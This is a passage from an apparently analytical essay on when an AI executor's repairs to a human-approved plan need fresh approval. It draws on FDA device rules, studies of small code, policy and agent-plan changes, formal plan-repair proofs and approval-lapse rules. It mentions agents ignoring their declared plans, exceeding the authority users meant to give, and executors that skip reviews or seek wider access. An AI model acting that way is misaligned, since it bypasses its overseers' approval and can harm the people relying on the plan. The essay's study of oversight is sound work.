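The process also requires more than resemblance. The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) explains that the new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. If the technology differs significantly, the FDA also reviews performance data to check that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different safety questions. An old predicate can be an advantage, since an older implant may have a long record of safe use. Partly for this reason, the agency decided against focusing on age after considering whether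 to draw public attention to devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old.

By law, a device can't serve as a predicate if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded. A manufacturer's voluntary recall doesn't disqualify a device. The 2023 document recommends avoiding predicates with design-related recalls or unresolved safety problems, but its advice isn't binding, and the FDA still listed it as a draft in March 2026.

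The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) tells manufacturers that change their own devices to compare each changed version with the one the agency most recently cleared, and to consider the combined effect of all changes since then. They need a new clearance when that effect could significantly alter safety or effectiveness, regardless of the number of changes. Once the agency clears the changed device, that version becomes the reference point for later changes, and the agency may have cleared it by comparing it with a predicate.

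## How often small changes to plans and designs do harm

A manufacturer that changes its own device has to judge whether the change could make the device less safe. An executor that wants to skip a review has to judge a repair in the same way. According to the probabilistic version of the argument, repairs this small rarely destroy an approved property. Researchers in several fields have measured how often small changes do such harm.

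Purushothaman and Perry (2005), in *Toward understanding the rhetoric of small source code changes*, studied changes that developers made to telephone software. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, made random changes to programs and ran the programs' tests. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, edited the rules for access to trade documents and worked out who could then see what.

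| Small change | Who chose it | What counted as harm | Share that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line of telephone software | Developers at work | A fault that somebody later fixed | Under 4% |
| One piece of code copied, deleted or swapped | Chance | The program didn't compile or failed a test | 63% |
| One edit to the text of an access policy | Researchers trying to loosen it | Somebody gained access, or a duty became weaker | 82% |
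| One data field moved to a less protected class | Researchers trying to loosen the policy | Somebody gained access, or a duty became weaker | 100% (6 of 6) |

Much of the wide variation in these rates comes from who chose the edits and what the researchers counted as harm. The number of edits isn't a cause, because every row concerns a single edit.

### Changes that developers make

Purushothaman and Perry tested an industry expert's claim that half of all one-line code changes are wrong. They used the change history of part of a telephone switching system, with nearly 2 million lines of code, and found that the true figure was far lower. This is the best evidence for the view that plans close to an approved original keep its approved properties.

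Purushothaman and Perry blamed a change for a fault if a later bug fix altered the same lines, a method they explain in *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, an earlier paper on the same system. With this method, they could blame a change for a fault that was already there. They would also miss faults that nobody found or that were fixed by altering a different line.

A rate just under 4% would be about 1 in 25. In the sleeping engineer example, skipping the review made sense only if the chance of losing the data was below 1 in 400, but most software faults are much less serious than losing a customer database. The developers also knew the system and had chosen their changes for a reason, so an executor that understands a company's servers less well may do worse.

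Less reassuringly, the same study reports that nearly 40% of changes that fixed faults led to further faults. An executor's repair also responds to something that has gone wrong, so bug fixes may be a better comparison than one-line changes in general. However, the earlier paper seems to base this figure on lines that somebody later changed again. If so, it leaves out fixes that nobody changed afterwards, and the rate for all fixes would be lower.

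Purushothaman and Perry also found that deleting up to ten lines caused no faults. This result may partly come from their method, because a later fix can't alter a line that is no longer there. It therefore doesn't establish that an executor can safely drop a step. Dropping the comparison from the database plan, for example, would violate one of the engineer's requirements.

### What a test can notice

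Random changes are much more likely to break a program than a developer's changes, but many cause no failure that the program's tests detect. Schulte and colleagues randomly copied, deleted or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs, choosing only places that the tests ran. On average, 36.8% of the altered programs still passed every test.

How harmless these changes look depends on what the tests check. About 27% of altered versions of bubble sort, a simple program that sorts numbers, passed tests that examined the output. When the researchers required only that the program compile and run without crashing, 84.8% passed. More than half of the changes therefore left a program that ran without crashing but failed the fuller tests. An executor that checks only whether each step can run applies something like the weaker test.

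Schulte and colleagues examined 35 of the altered bubble sorts that had passed and confirmed that all sorted correctly. In 12, the only difference was the spacing of the output. That was acceptable for sorting, but another program that relied on the original spacing might fail.

Weak tests may explain some of the apparent resilience of larger programs. In working software projects, whose tests covered about 38% of the code on average, 43.7% of the changes passed the tests, compared with 26.7% in four small sorting programs whose tests covered all the code. Poor testing can't be the whole explanation, since even the thoroughly tested programs survived more than a fifth of the changes.

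The researchers also made many changes in a row to a 175-line sorting program, discarding any version that failed a test. After 250 successful changes, they still had 100 versions that passed. These programs could be very different from the original, but they kept the tested behaviour because the researchers tested them after each change. An executor that can check every approved property after every repair could likewise move far from the approved plan without losing any of those properties.

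### Edits that loosen access rules

Lee and Lee studied certificates of origin, which state where goods come from. Their example policy lets a customer's AI agent read some fields for customs clearance but requires the system to hide the names of the companies involved. They fixed a list of 90 single edits in advance and tested each on 344,512 possible requests for data.

Of the 84 edits to the policy, 69 gave somebody new access or weakened a duty, such as the duty to hide names. The other 15 had no effect, sometimes because another rule was already stricter than the one the edit loosened.

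The remaining six edits didn't change the policy's text, so the distance between the old and new texts was zero. Each moved the name of the exporter, the producer or the company receiving the goods into a less protected class of data. The rule about hiding names then covered two names instead of three, and all six edits gave somebody new access.

These changes affect very few decisions. Moving a name from the most protected class to the least protected let through 80 requests that the policy had previously refused, about 0.02% of the total. But one such request is enough to harm a company that wants to keep its name confidential. Premise 3 may be true here, since little changed in what happens, but premise 4 is false.

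Lee and Lee chose the edits to represent ways of loosening the policy, and they warn that the results don't show how often harmful edits occur in practice. The 82% figure is therefore a poor estimate for an executor making ordinary repairs. It is more relevant to an executor whose objective rewards wider access, because that executor would look for such edits.

The study also tested automatic checks that decide which edits need closer review. A check that looked only at the policy's text missed all six reclassifications. Under a literal reading of its rules, it also missed 33 of the 69 text edits that had an effect. A broader reading caught all 69 but also flagged the 15 edits that had no effect. Lee and Lee didn't measure whether human reviewers would have recognised the harmful edits once they were flagged.

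### Edits to the plans that AI agents receive

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the case of an executor with a plan. The researchers analysed 21,120 attempts by AI agents to fix software bugs. All the agents used the program SWE-agent with one of four language models. SWE-agent's standard plan has four steps: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and check the result. The researchers compared this plan with seven alternatives, including no plan, a plan with one step missing and a plan with two steps in a different order.

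"Harm" here means failing to fix a bug. With the standard plan, the agents fixed 64.8% of 500 bugs using Devstral-small, 56.3% using GPT-5 mini, 39.4% using DeepSeek-R1 and 38.4% using DeepSeek-V3.

Removing the final check from the plan hurt GPT-5 mini's performance badly, because the model had relied on that step to find and correct its own mistakes. It made little difference to DeepSeek-V3, which tended to skip the check when it had no plan. Removing the step that reproduces the bug hurt Devstral-small's performance more. In some cases, a plan with a missing step led to worse results than no plan.

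Asking for a summary of the changes at the end made almost no difference for three of the models. But DeepSeek-R1 began to produce malformed commands, which Liu and colleagues observed on 413 of the bugs, and its success rate fell sharply. An engineer reviewing the new plan would have had little reason to expect this, since the edit looks like the safest one.

When the plan had agents change the code before reproducing the bug, success fell moderately for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small. DeepSeek-V3 fixed 196 bugs, compared with 191 in the standard order, but after the researchers allowed for chance, its success rate was slightly lower, at 38% compared with 38.3%.

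Chance matters a lot in such experiments. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times without changing it. GPT-5 mini had the same result all three times on 401 of the 500 bugs, and DeepSeek-R1 on only 287, so results varied on 20% of the bugs for GPT-5 mini and 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Someone who edits a plan, runs it once and sees it fail can't tell whether the edit caused the failure.

Edits can also help. Without a plan, each model reliably fixed between 4 and 16 bugs that it hadn't fixed with the standard plan. In the cases the researchers inspected, the standard plan had led the agent to write a faulty test and then keep changing the code to satisfy it.

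These results measure whether agents succeed, not whether they act safely. An agent can fix a bug and still delete a user's files or exceed its authority. Newer models may also cope better with small changes to their instructions.

### When the agent doesn't follow the written plan

The agents in these experiments often ignored the plan. Devstral-small usually reproduced the bug before changing the code, even when the plan put the code change first. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easier bugs. Editing a plan may therefore not change what an agent does, and an agent may act differently even when nobody has edited the plan.

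Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often agents followed plans they had written themselves. The agents worked on websites, software bugs and simulated household tasks. Each agent's instructions included its plan, but nothing forced it to follow the steps. The researchers counted a plan as followed if the agent carried out every checkable step in the stated order, with any number of other actions in between.

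Agents followed between 12.1% and 67.9% of their plans, depending on the model and the type of task. They followed longer plans less often. On household tasks, Gemma-4-26B followed 49.6% of plans with four or five steps but only 4.8% of those with six or seven. These figures are rough because the automatic check often disagreed with two people who reviewed 100 of the runs. The two reviewers disagreed with each other about as often.

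Oota and colleagues had a language model rate the quality of plans for the household tasks, and highly rated plans were hardly more likely to work. The correlation between a plan's rating and its success was never stronger than 0.18, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For an agent of this kind, a small difference between two written plans is weak evidence that it will do nearly the same thing. An approver would learn more by comparing the approved plan with a log of the agent's actions, or could use software that runs the approved steps itself.

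Travel itineraries avoid this difficulty because the revised bookings are the result. Yuan and colleagues found that repair and full replanning succeeded about equally often when one booking fell through. They also tested 200 cases in which two or three bookings fell through at once. The best replanning system produced a valid itinerary in 93.0% of these cases and kept 57% of the original. The repair system succeeded in 89.0% and kept 87%. Twelve of its 22 failures came from running out of time.

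A third method, in which a language model edited the itinerary directly, kept about as much of it as the repair system did but succeeded in only 67.0% to 75.5% of cases, depending on the model. Two methods can make similarly small changes but differ in how often they work. We can't tell from the study whether closer itineraries were more likely to be valid, because the researchers measured the share kept only for successful revisions. The methods also differed in other ways, such as how many attempts they could make.

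### The Hyatt Regency walkways

A well-known small design change in engineering contributed to the deaths of 114 people on 17 July 1981, when two suspended walkways collapsed into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City. The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one.

In the original design, steel rods ran from the ceiling through the fourth-floor beams and down to the second-floor walkway. A nut under each fourth-floor beam supported only the fourth-floor walkway, because the lower walkway hung from the same rods further down. During construction, the builders replaced each rod with two shorter ones, one from the ceiling to the fourth-floor beam and the other from that beam to the walkway below.

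The second-floor walkway now hung from the fourth-floor beams, so the nuts under those beams had to support both walkways. This doubled the load on these connections, although the weight of the walkways and the load on the ceiling stayed the same.

The National Bureau of Standards, the US government agency that investigated the collapse, reported in 1982 that the original design was inadequate too. Its connections would have had only about 60% of the strength expected under the city's building code. The connections as built carried twice the load, so they had about 30%, and the walkways could support little more than their own weight. The original design would probably have survived that evening because each connection would have carried about half as much. But it was less safe than people assumed, so premises 1 and 3 were both false.

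The engineering firm put its review stamp on drawings that showed the shorter rods, but the mistake remained. A review reduces the expected loss only if the reviewer works out what the change does, which here meant calculating the new load on the connection.

The collapse shows how large the loss from one change can be, but not how often such changes do harm, because nobody knows how many similar changes to other buildings were harmless.

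### Turning a rate into a decision

Suppose a certain kind of repair has a 0.5% chance of causing a $10,000 loss. The average loss per repair is

0.005 × $10,000 = $50.

A $20 review is therefore worth paying for if it always catches the problem. If it catches four bad repairs out of five, it still saves $40 on average. If it catches fewer than two in five, it saves less than it costs. A reviewer who reads only the text of an access policy would catch none of Lee and Lee's six reclassifications, so that review would be a waste of money even though all six did harm.

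A low fault rate alone doesn't justify skipping a review. Suppose 4% of one-line changes cause a fault, and a $20 review catches four faults out of five. The review pays for itself if the average fault costs more than $625, since 0.04 × 0.8 × $625 = $20. So whether the defender is right depends on the cost of the faults, which Purushothaman and Perry's rate doesn't include.

The average can also hide large differences in risk between repairs. Suppose 99 repairs in 100 switch to another internal link and never do harm, while the other one changes when the executor deletes data and has a 50% chance of causing a $10,000 loss. The average risk is again 0.5%, and reviewing every repair for $20 would again be worthwhile. But reviewing only the changes to deletions would prevent the same losses for an average of 20 cents per repair. An unreviewed change to a deletion causes an average loss of $5,000,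 so an executor that relied on the overall average would greatly underestimate the danger of such a change.

The average for ordinary repairs is an even poorer guide when the executor searches for the cheapest repair, since harmful repairs are often cheap.

Rare, very large losses are a different problem because their average cost may be impossible to estimate from experience. A 1 in 20,000 chance of losing $1 million also costs $50 per repair on average. After 1,000 repairs, a company facing the $10,000 losses would probably have had about five and could estimate the risk. A company facing the $1 million loss would have a 95% chance of having had none. Judging by its records, the repairs would seem free of risk and the $20 spent reviewing each one would seem wasted.

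Purushothaman and Perry relay Gerald Weinberg's account of a one-character change to a line of code that caused an error costing a company $1.6 billion. If one in a million one-line changes did that much damage, the average cost would be $1,600 per change. Yet the telephone software's history contains only about 7,000 one-line changes, so there would be a more than 99% chance that none of them caused such a loss.

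A company may also have good reason to pay more for a review than the average loss the review would prevent. If losing $1 million would bankrupt the company, spending $60 to remove a risk that costs $50 on average can be sensible, just as buying insurance can be.

Skipping a perfectly reliable $20 review would save the company in this example money on average only if the chance of a $1 million loss were below 1 in 50,000. Showing that the chance is that low would take a record of about 150,000 similar repairs without such a loss, which few companies will have.

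## When closeness does guarantee the property

An executor doesn't need a long record of similar repairs if it can prove that a repair keeps the approved property. Researchers in planning and control engineering have identified several conditions that allow such a proof. Only one of the conditions below depends on how many steps the executor changes.

### A substitute that does the same job

Suppose the executor replaces one step with another that has exactly the same requirements and effects. The state before the step is the same as in the approved plan, so the substitute can run. The state after it is also the same, so every later step does what it did before. The two plans therefore produce the same sequence of states, and the new plan keeps any approved property that depends only on that sequence.

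The proof doesn't require an exact match. The substitute may differ in facts that neither the property nor any later step mentions, such as whether it writes a log file. If the states after the substitution agree on all other facts, the next step can run in both plans. It also makes the same facts true or false in both, so the states still agree afterwards. The same argument applies to each remaining step.

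If only the goal matters, the condition can be looser still. Siddiqui and Haslum work backwards from the goal through the later steps to find which facts must be true when the replaced part ends. In the database plan, once the engineer's missing preconditions are written down, a replacement for the copying step must leave four facts true: writes are off, the old database exists, the new server is running and the new server holds a copy. A replacement of any length that does this gives a plan that reaches the goal.

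The looser condition doesn't protect the other approved properties. Those four facts also stay true if a substitute copies the data through outside storage, or if it copies the data, deletes the old database and then restores it from the new copy. In the second case, the company has only an unchecked copy between the deletion and the restore. To prove that a substitute keeps a property, the executor has to compare everything the property refers to, including prices, where the data goes and any new states along the way.

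### Steps that can trade places

Two neighbouring steps can run in either order and lead to the same state if neither supplies or destroys anything the other needs, and neither destroys anything the other supplies. Swapping them changes only the state between them, so a property that must hold at every moment needs to be rechecked only in that state.

Swapping steps 5 and 6 of the database plan meets this condition, and the new server still holds a verified complete copy between the two steps. An executor can move a step more than one place by making a series of such swaps and checking each one.

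*Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans* (Bäckström, 1998) gives the example of a nine-step plan for assembling a toy car. The air container must be pressurised before the tyres are inflated, and the tyres must be inflated before the wheels go on, but the wheels can go on before or after the top. Done one at a time, the nine steps take 29 units of time. Removing unnecessary constraints, so that some steps can overlap, cuts this to 25. Putting the top on before the wheels cuts it to 16.

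Even if the wheels and the top can go on in either order, they can't go on simultaneously, because the chassis can be at only one workstation at a time. Bäckström warns that two steps that can run in either order may still interfere if they overlap. An executor that saves time by running such steps in parallel needs a separate proof that this is safe.

Some steps can trade places only as a group. Siddiqui and Haslum describe a robot hand that moves blocks. It can't pick up a second block while holding the first, so it can't mix the steps of two moves, but it can do either move first.

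The main weakness of these proofs is that they depend on the list of preconditions. With the engineer's original table, 60 of the 720 possible orders of the database plan count as valid. Once the engineer adds the missing preconditions, only the approved order and the one that swaps steps 5 and 6 are still valid. The 58 orders ruled out include the one that loses 600 records.

The guarantee also depends on which goals are listed. Siddiqui and Haslum (2015), in *Continuing Plan Quality Optimisation*, point out that a step that destroys a fact can come after a step that supplies it if nothing later relies on that fact. Suppose one step clears the log and another writes an entry in it. If no later step reads the log and no listed goal requires the entry, the planner may clear the log last, even if an engineer wanted to read the entry the next morning.

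### Properties that some edits can't break

A plan never contacts outsiders if none of its steps does. Deleting one step or ten, or reordering the rest, can't change that, because the remaining steps still contact nobody outside. However, deleting even one step can prevent the plan from achieving its goal.

Whether an edit is safe in this way depends on the form of the property:

| Approved property | Deleting steps | Reordering steps | Adding a step |
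|---|---|---|---|
| No data leaves the company's machines | Safe | Safe | Safe if the new step sends nothing outside |
| The cost stays under the ceiling | Safe | Safe | Safe if the new total is under the ceiling |
| A verified complete copy exists at every moment | Can break it | Can break it | Safe if the new step leaves the data and the copies alone |
| Users end on the new server with all their data | Can break it | Can break it | Safe if the new step affects neither the data nor anything later steps need |

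The entries marked "safe" assume that the remaining steps still do what they did before. In the classical model they always do, but what a real command does often depends on settings. Suppose one step selects the internal network and the copying command uses whichever network is selected. If the executor deletes the selection step, the copying command looks the same but may send the data outside. Deleting a step that compresses the data could also make the copying more expensive and raise the total cost.

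### A margin and a limit on each edit

The number of edits matters when the original plan has a margin and each edit can use up only a limited amount of it. The most that one edit can use up is the sensitivity bound. If a plan costs c, the ceiling is B and no edit adds more than L, then k edits are certain to stay within the ceiling as long as

c + kL ≤ B, or k ≤ (B − c) / L.

Suppose the ceiling is $1,000, the plan costs $820 and each edit adds at most $50. Then (1,000 − 820) / 50 = 3.6, so three edits keep the total within the ceiling, at $970 or less. A fourth could bring it to $1,020. Four edits may still stay within the ceiling, but this proof doesn't guarantee it.

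The bound has to hold for every edit the executor is allowed to make, not just typical ones, especially if the executor searches many edits and may find an exception. It must also hold after earlier edits. Adding a 50-cent check to each of 80 files costs $40, which is within the $50 bound. But if an earlier edit split each file into ten parts at no cost, adding the check to every part costs $400. One way to guarantee the bound is to have software reject any edit that adds more than $50.

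Some yes-or-no properties can be given a margin too. A requirement that at least one verified copy exist has no margin if there is only one copy. If there are three at every moment and each edit can destroy at most one, at least one copy will remain after any two edits. This works only if the copies are separate, which PocketOS's database and backups were not.

### A tube around the approved run

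For vehicles, machines and other physical systems, engineers can measure how similar two runs are at each moment. They often state requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about how things change over time, such as "the temperature always stays between 2 °C and 8 °C" or "the truck arrives within four hours."

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, define how far a run is from violating such a claim. The distance between two runs, s and s′, is the largest gap between them at any one time:

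ρ(s, s′) = supₜ d(s(t), s′(t)),

where d measures the gap at time t and "sup" means, roughly, the maximum. If a run satisfies the claim, its robustness degree, ε, is its distance from the nearest run that violates it. One can picture a tube of radius ε around the run. Every run that stays inside the tube also satisfies the claim, since any violating run is at least ε away.

Suppose a refrigerated truck carries vaccines that must stay between 2 °C and 8 °C, and on the approved route their temperature would range from 3.5 °C to 6 °C. The temperature comes within 1.5 degrees of the lower limit and 2 degrees of the upper one, so the run's robustness degree is 1.5. If a road closes and the detour keeps the temperature within 1 degree of the approved run at every moment, the vaccines will stay within the limits.

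For complicated claims, the exact degree may be hard to compute, so Fainekos and Pappas give a way to estimate it. The method takes the margin of each basic condition, then uses the smallest for "and" or "always" and the largest for "or" or "eventually". For a run that satisfies the claim, the estimate is never too high, but it can be too low. For example, suppose a signal must always be either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1, and it stays at 0. It could move almost 2 units in either direction without violating this requirement, but the estimate is 1. An executor that relied on the estimate would reject some safe repairs, but an inflated margin wouldn't lead it to accept an unsafe one.

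This gives an exact, provable form of premise 4, that a small change in what happens leaves the property intact. For the truck, "small" means less than 1.5 degrees. But this doesn't establish premise 3, that changing only a few steps changes what happens only a little. A detour may change only one road in the route and still leave the truck in traffic for three hours on a hot afternoon.

The tube can also be a poor measure of delays. A truck running five minutes behind schedule may be several kilometres from its planned position for most of the journey and still arrive before its deadline. Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, therefore add a measure of how far events can shift in time without changing whether the claim is true. If the truck is due at 5:00 and planned to arrive at 4:50, it will still be on time with any delay under ten minutes.

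Neither measure helps much when small errors grow quickly. Suppose a robot starts 1 cm from its planned position and the error grows as eᵗ, where t is the time in seconds. After five seconds the error is e⁵ cm, or about 1.5 m. If the tube has a radius of 50 cm, the robot leaves it after 3.9 seconds. Placing the robot ten times more accurately at the start would delay this by only 2.3 seconds.

According to *A Science of CPS Robustness*, systems that combine software with physical machinery are typically not robust, and a small departure from the designers' assumptions can cause a large change in behaviour. Good control can prevent this. If the robot corrects its course so that the error shrinks as e⁻ᵗ, the same 1 cm error is less than a tenth of a millimetre after five seconds. The guarantee then comes from the robot's ability to correct errors, so an engineer has to show that the robot can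 still do this after the repair.

### Redoing only the broken part of a proof

An executor may also be able to reuse the reasoning that showed the original plan was correct. *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse* (Kambhampati and Hendler, 1992) describes PRIAR, a program that stores this reasoning with the plan. The stored reasoning, or validation structure, is a set of causal links, including links from the initial state and to the goal.

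The proof is sound if every precondition and every part of the goal has a link that no other step threatens. When the situation or the goal changes, PRIAR looks for missing or broken links and adds tasks to restore them. It also removes steps that no longer contribute to the goal. Kambhampati and Hendler show that these repairs don't break any other links. An ordinary planner then works out the details of the new tasks.

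With the missing preconditions written down, the six steps of the database plan have 13 preconditions in total, so the proof has 13 links, not counting those to the goal. Suppose the executor replaces the copying step. It has to re-establish the four links that begin or end at that step. Another four start before it and end after it, because later steps require writes to be off, the old database to exist and the new server to be running. The executor has to check that the substitute preserves these conditions. It doesn't have to recheck the other five links.

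Copying the data over the backup link passes these checks. Moving the data fails them because it destroys the old database. The checks on links that span the changed step catch damage that the validation footprint can miss.

Kambhampati and Hendler note that PRIAR guarantees only that a modified plan is correct according to the planner's model, so the plan may still fail in the real world if the model is incomplete. The modified plan may also be worse than one made from scratch, since the links don't record which plans people prefer. If other specialists have based their own work on the plan, the planner has to keep track of their requirements separately.

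### Finding a repair and checking one

In one test, PRIAR took 1,759 seconds to plan a 12-block stacking problem from scratch and 77 seconds when it started from a plan for three blocks. But Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* that, in the worst case, modifying an old plan is as hard as making a new one, even if the old and new goals differ in a single fact.

Keeping as much of the old plan as possible can make planning harder. Nebel and Koehler found a class of problems that a planner can solve quickly from scratch, but for which finding out how many old steps a new plan can keep is NP-complete. Computer scientists generally believe that no fast method solves every problem of that kind. Nebel and Koehler recommend keeping as many old steps as possible only when those steps are important in themselves, as they may be when someone has already approved them.

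These results are about finding a plan, so they don't show that checking one is hard. To check a repaired database plan against the model, the executor goes through six steps, tests 13 preconditions, adds up the costs and looks at each state. This work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the plan, regardless of how long the executor took to find the repair or whether it started from the approved plan.

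Checking stays manageable even when the plan leaves the order of some steps open. Twenty steps that can run in any order have about 2.4 quintillion possible sequences, but the executor doesn't have to try them all. Nebel and Bäckström (1994), in *On the Computational Complexity of Temporal Projection, Planning, and Plan Validation*, proved that if each action has the same effects in every situation, the time needed to check such a plan grows no faster than a fixed power of its size.

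### When a guarantee is worth having

When the model covers the property, the executor usually doesn't need to rely on closeness, because it can check the repaired plan directly. If it knows the costs of all six steps, for example, it can add them up and compare the total with the ceiling, which is easier than proving a limit on what any edit could add.

If the approval rested on human judgement, the executor often can't check the property directly, so it would be useful to know that a nearby plan keeps it. But nobody knows a sensitivity bound for most such judgements. Suppose the database plan includes a notice to customers that the engineer found clear and tactful. No formula limits how much less tactful one edit could make it, and adding the word "not" can reverse its meaning. So closeness seems to guarantee a property mainly when the executor could check that property directly.

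Checking a plan directly can take a long time, even with a good model. Suppose a full simulation of a factory plan takes 40 hours. Engineers might instead spend 100 hours working out a limit on how much each permitted edit can affect the result. Checking a repair against that limit then takes one hour. After three repairs, they have spent 103 hours, compared with 120 for three full simulations. This works well for a factory that makes many similar repairs, but it doesn't help when the property to be preserved is tact.

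An executor doesn't need to understand a judgement to leave its basis unchanged. If the engineer approved the wording of the notice and the repair only sends the data over a different cable, the same customers receive the same words at the same time. The notice is as tactful as it was before, even though nobody has defined tact. This meets the first condition, because the substitute matches the original in every respect that mattered to the judgement. The executor does need a record of what the judgement depended on, but that is usually much easier to write than a definition of the property.

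That record can still have gaps. If the notice promises that service will return within an hour and the backup link is half as fast, the promise may now be false even though its wording is the same. The engineer would have to record that the notice depends on the copying time as well as its own text.

This reply defends inheritance for many human judgements, but the number of changed steps still isn't a good guide to whether a judgement carries over. The executor could replace every copying command without affecting the notice, as long as the copying took no longer, while a single edit to the notice could ruin it. The reply fails for judgements about the whole plan. If the engineer approved the plan because it seemed simple enough to fix by hand at three in the morning, every step contributed to that judgement, so the executor can't rule out that even a small edit would change the engineer's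 mind.

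## Whether permission extends to a plan the approver never saw

An executor may be able to prove that a repair keeps every approved property, but it can't tell from the proof whether the engineer has allowed the repair. Premise 5 is supposed to supply that permission by counting a plan as approved if it has the properties that led the approver to accept the original.

Suppose the executor switches to a backup link inside the company at 2 a.m., and the new plan has all four properties the engineer wrote down. The engineer knew that the payroll team needs that link overnight, but had no reason to mention payroll because the approved plan didn't use the link. The new plan delays everyone's wages, so the engineer would have refused it.

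Mittal and colleagues cite research by Pochampally and colleagues, who found that users often feel regret when an agent exceeds the authority they meant to give it, even if the task succeeds.

In *The Scope of Consent* (2021), the philosopher Tom Dougherty argues that the actions a person permits by consenting depend on evidence about how to interpret what the person said or did. If they depended only on what the person privately intended, the engineer's approval wouldn't cover the payroll link, but the executor couldn't have known that.

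On this view, the executor may have permission to use the backup link if nothing available to it suggests otherwise. A booking in the company's shared calendar could change that, even if the engineer never mentioned it. The form of the approval also matters, because an engineer who signs off on six exact commands gives less evidence of accepting substitutes than one who writes "get this moved by morning". The switch is at a plan distance of 2 in all these cases, so the distance doesn't determine whether the executor has permission. Dougherty writes about consent between people, and someone could deny that the account applies to instructions given to an AI system.

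An approver can avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing in advance a rule for when an approval lapses. An exact-version approval covers only the plan the approver saw. A dependency-based approval lasts until something it was based on changes. Under discretion within purpose, the executor may make any change the approver would clearly accept.

| What happens | Exact version | Dependencies | Purpose |
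|---|---|---|---|
| The executor wants to rename a log file | Ask | Carry on | Carry on |
| It wants a backup link that nobody else needs | Ask | Carry on, unless the approval relied on the usual link | Carry on |
| It wants the backup link that payroll needs | Ask | Carry on, unless somebody recorded the conflict | Ask, if it can find out about payroll |
| The plan stays the same, but network maintenance begins | Carry on | Ask, if somebody recorded the assumption | Ask, if it can find out about the maintenance |

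### Approving one exact version

Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, describe how their company, MewDesign, uses exact-version approval for its coding agents. One agent writes a plan, a person approves it, and another agent writes the code. Approval of version 1 doesn't authorise version 2. A person must also approve the exact revision of the code before an agent releases it for testing, and only people can release it to customers.

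In one case, a review led to a new revision of code that had already passed its tests, and the earlier approval and test results lapsed. About an hour later, an agent found that the automatic checks on the new revision were from an earlier state of the project, and it stopped instead of reusing them. Nobody had to judge whether the new revision was close enough to the old one.

The rule's main advantage is that it doesn't require a list of approved properties and lets the approver apply reasons that nobody wrote down. For example, an engineer who sees "backup link" in a plan may remember that the link matters for payroll.

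The same case shows that the rule can delay work. A person replied to the plan after 42 minutes, but the software didn't accept the reply as an approval because it contained extra words. The work waited another two hours for a reply in the required form. Pang and colleagues didn't measure how much of people's time the approvals took, and their evidence comes from one company over a few days.

Exact-version approval also leaves some details of execution open. Many different programs could carry out version 1 of a MewDesign plan, which is why the company requires separate approval of the code. If the database plan specifies only "copy the data to the new server", the executor can use any link, or an outside storage company, without changing the version.

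The more detail the plan includes, the more often the executor has to ask for permission, and people may stop reading the requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 20.6% said they approved requests by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

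Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. They describe a more worrying experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

Asking more questions can therefore give less protection. Suppose an executor makes 100 repairs, five of them harmful. If it asks about all 100, a weary engineer who catches one harmful repair in five will stop one. If it asks only about the 20 that look riskiest, those might include four of the five harmful repairs. An engineer with time to read 20 requests might catch four in five of these, or about three.

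Salerno and colleagues warn against having the executor learn from past approvals which changes it can stop asking about, because someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or in a hurry.

### Approvals that rest on recorded facts

Dependency-based approval reduces the number of questions by recording what the approval relied on. Suppose a buyer approves an order because the supplier's rating is 80 and the company's minimum is 70. The rating then rises to 90. Zhang (2026), in *VirtualSet*, built software that lets the company keep the approval if only the minimum matters, or require a new one if the buyer was vouching for the rating they saw.

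To test the software, Zhang issued approvals, made one change to each database or its rules, and then tried to use the original approvals. In all 40 cases, the search behind the approval still selected the same items. The software kept 22 approvals and blocked 18, as Zhang had specified beforehand.

Some approvals relied on one link between records, such as the link from an order to its supplier. Others relied on a further link, such as the one from the supplier to its certificate. When Zhang pointed the further link at a new set of records with identical contents, only the approvals that had used that link lapsed. Approvals remained valid after changes to things they hadn't used.

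In another test, Zhang compared the dependency checks with cancelling an approval after any change to the data. The approved action was still legitimate in 72 of 90 trials. The dependency checks allowed all 72, while cancelling after any change allowed only 27. Both methods blocked all 18 illegitimate actions. A simpler check, which looked at the selected records but not at the records they were linked to, let nine of them through.

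These results depend on an accurate list of what each approval relies on. In one experiment, an approval relied on the status of an employee's device, but Zhang deliberately listed the employee's own status instead. The software then accepted both approvals that should have lapsed. When Zhang added the status of an unrelated department and an unrelated device to the list, the software rejected four of six valid approvals.

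Zhang chose the changes, so 22 in 40 isn't an estimate of how many approvals would survive in ordinary use. The changes were also to data and rules, not to the steps of a plan.

The idea extends to plans fairly naturally. If the engineer's approval relied on the data staying inside the company, but not on which cable carried it, the executor could change cables without asking. But it is hard to list everything the approval relied on. Zhang's software works out most of its list from the database search, which specifies every field it reads. The engineer approved the plan after reading it and thinking about it, and no software recorded what the engineer had in mind. The list would probably omit the payroll team's need for the backup link, and the executor would proceed without asking.

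### Discretion within the approver's purpose

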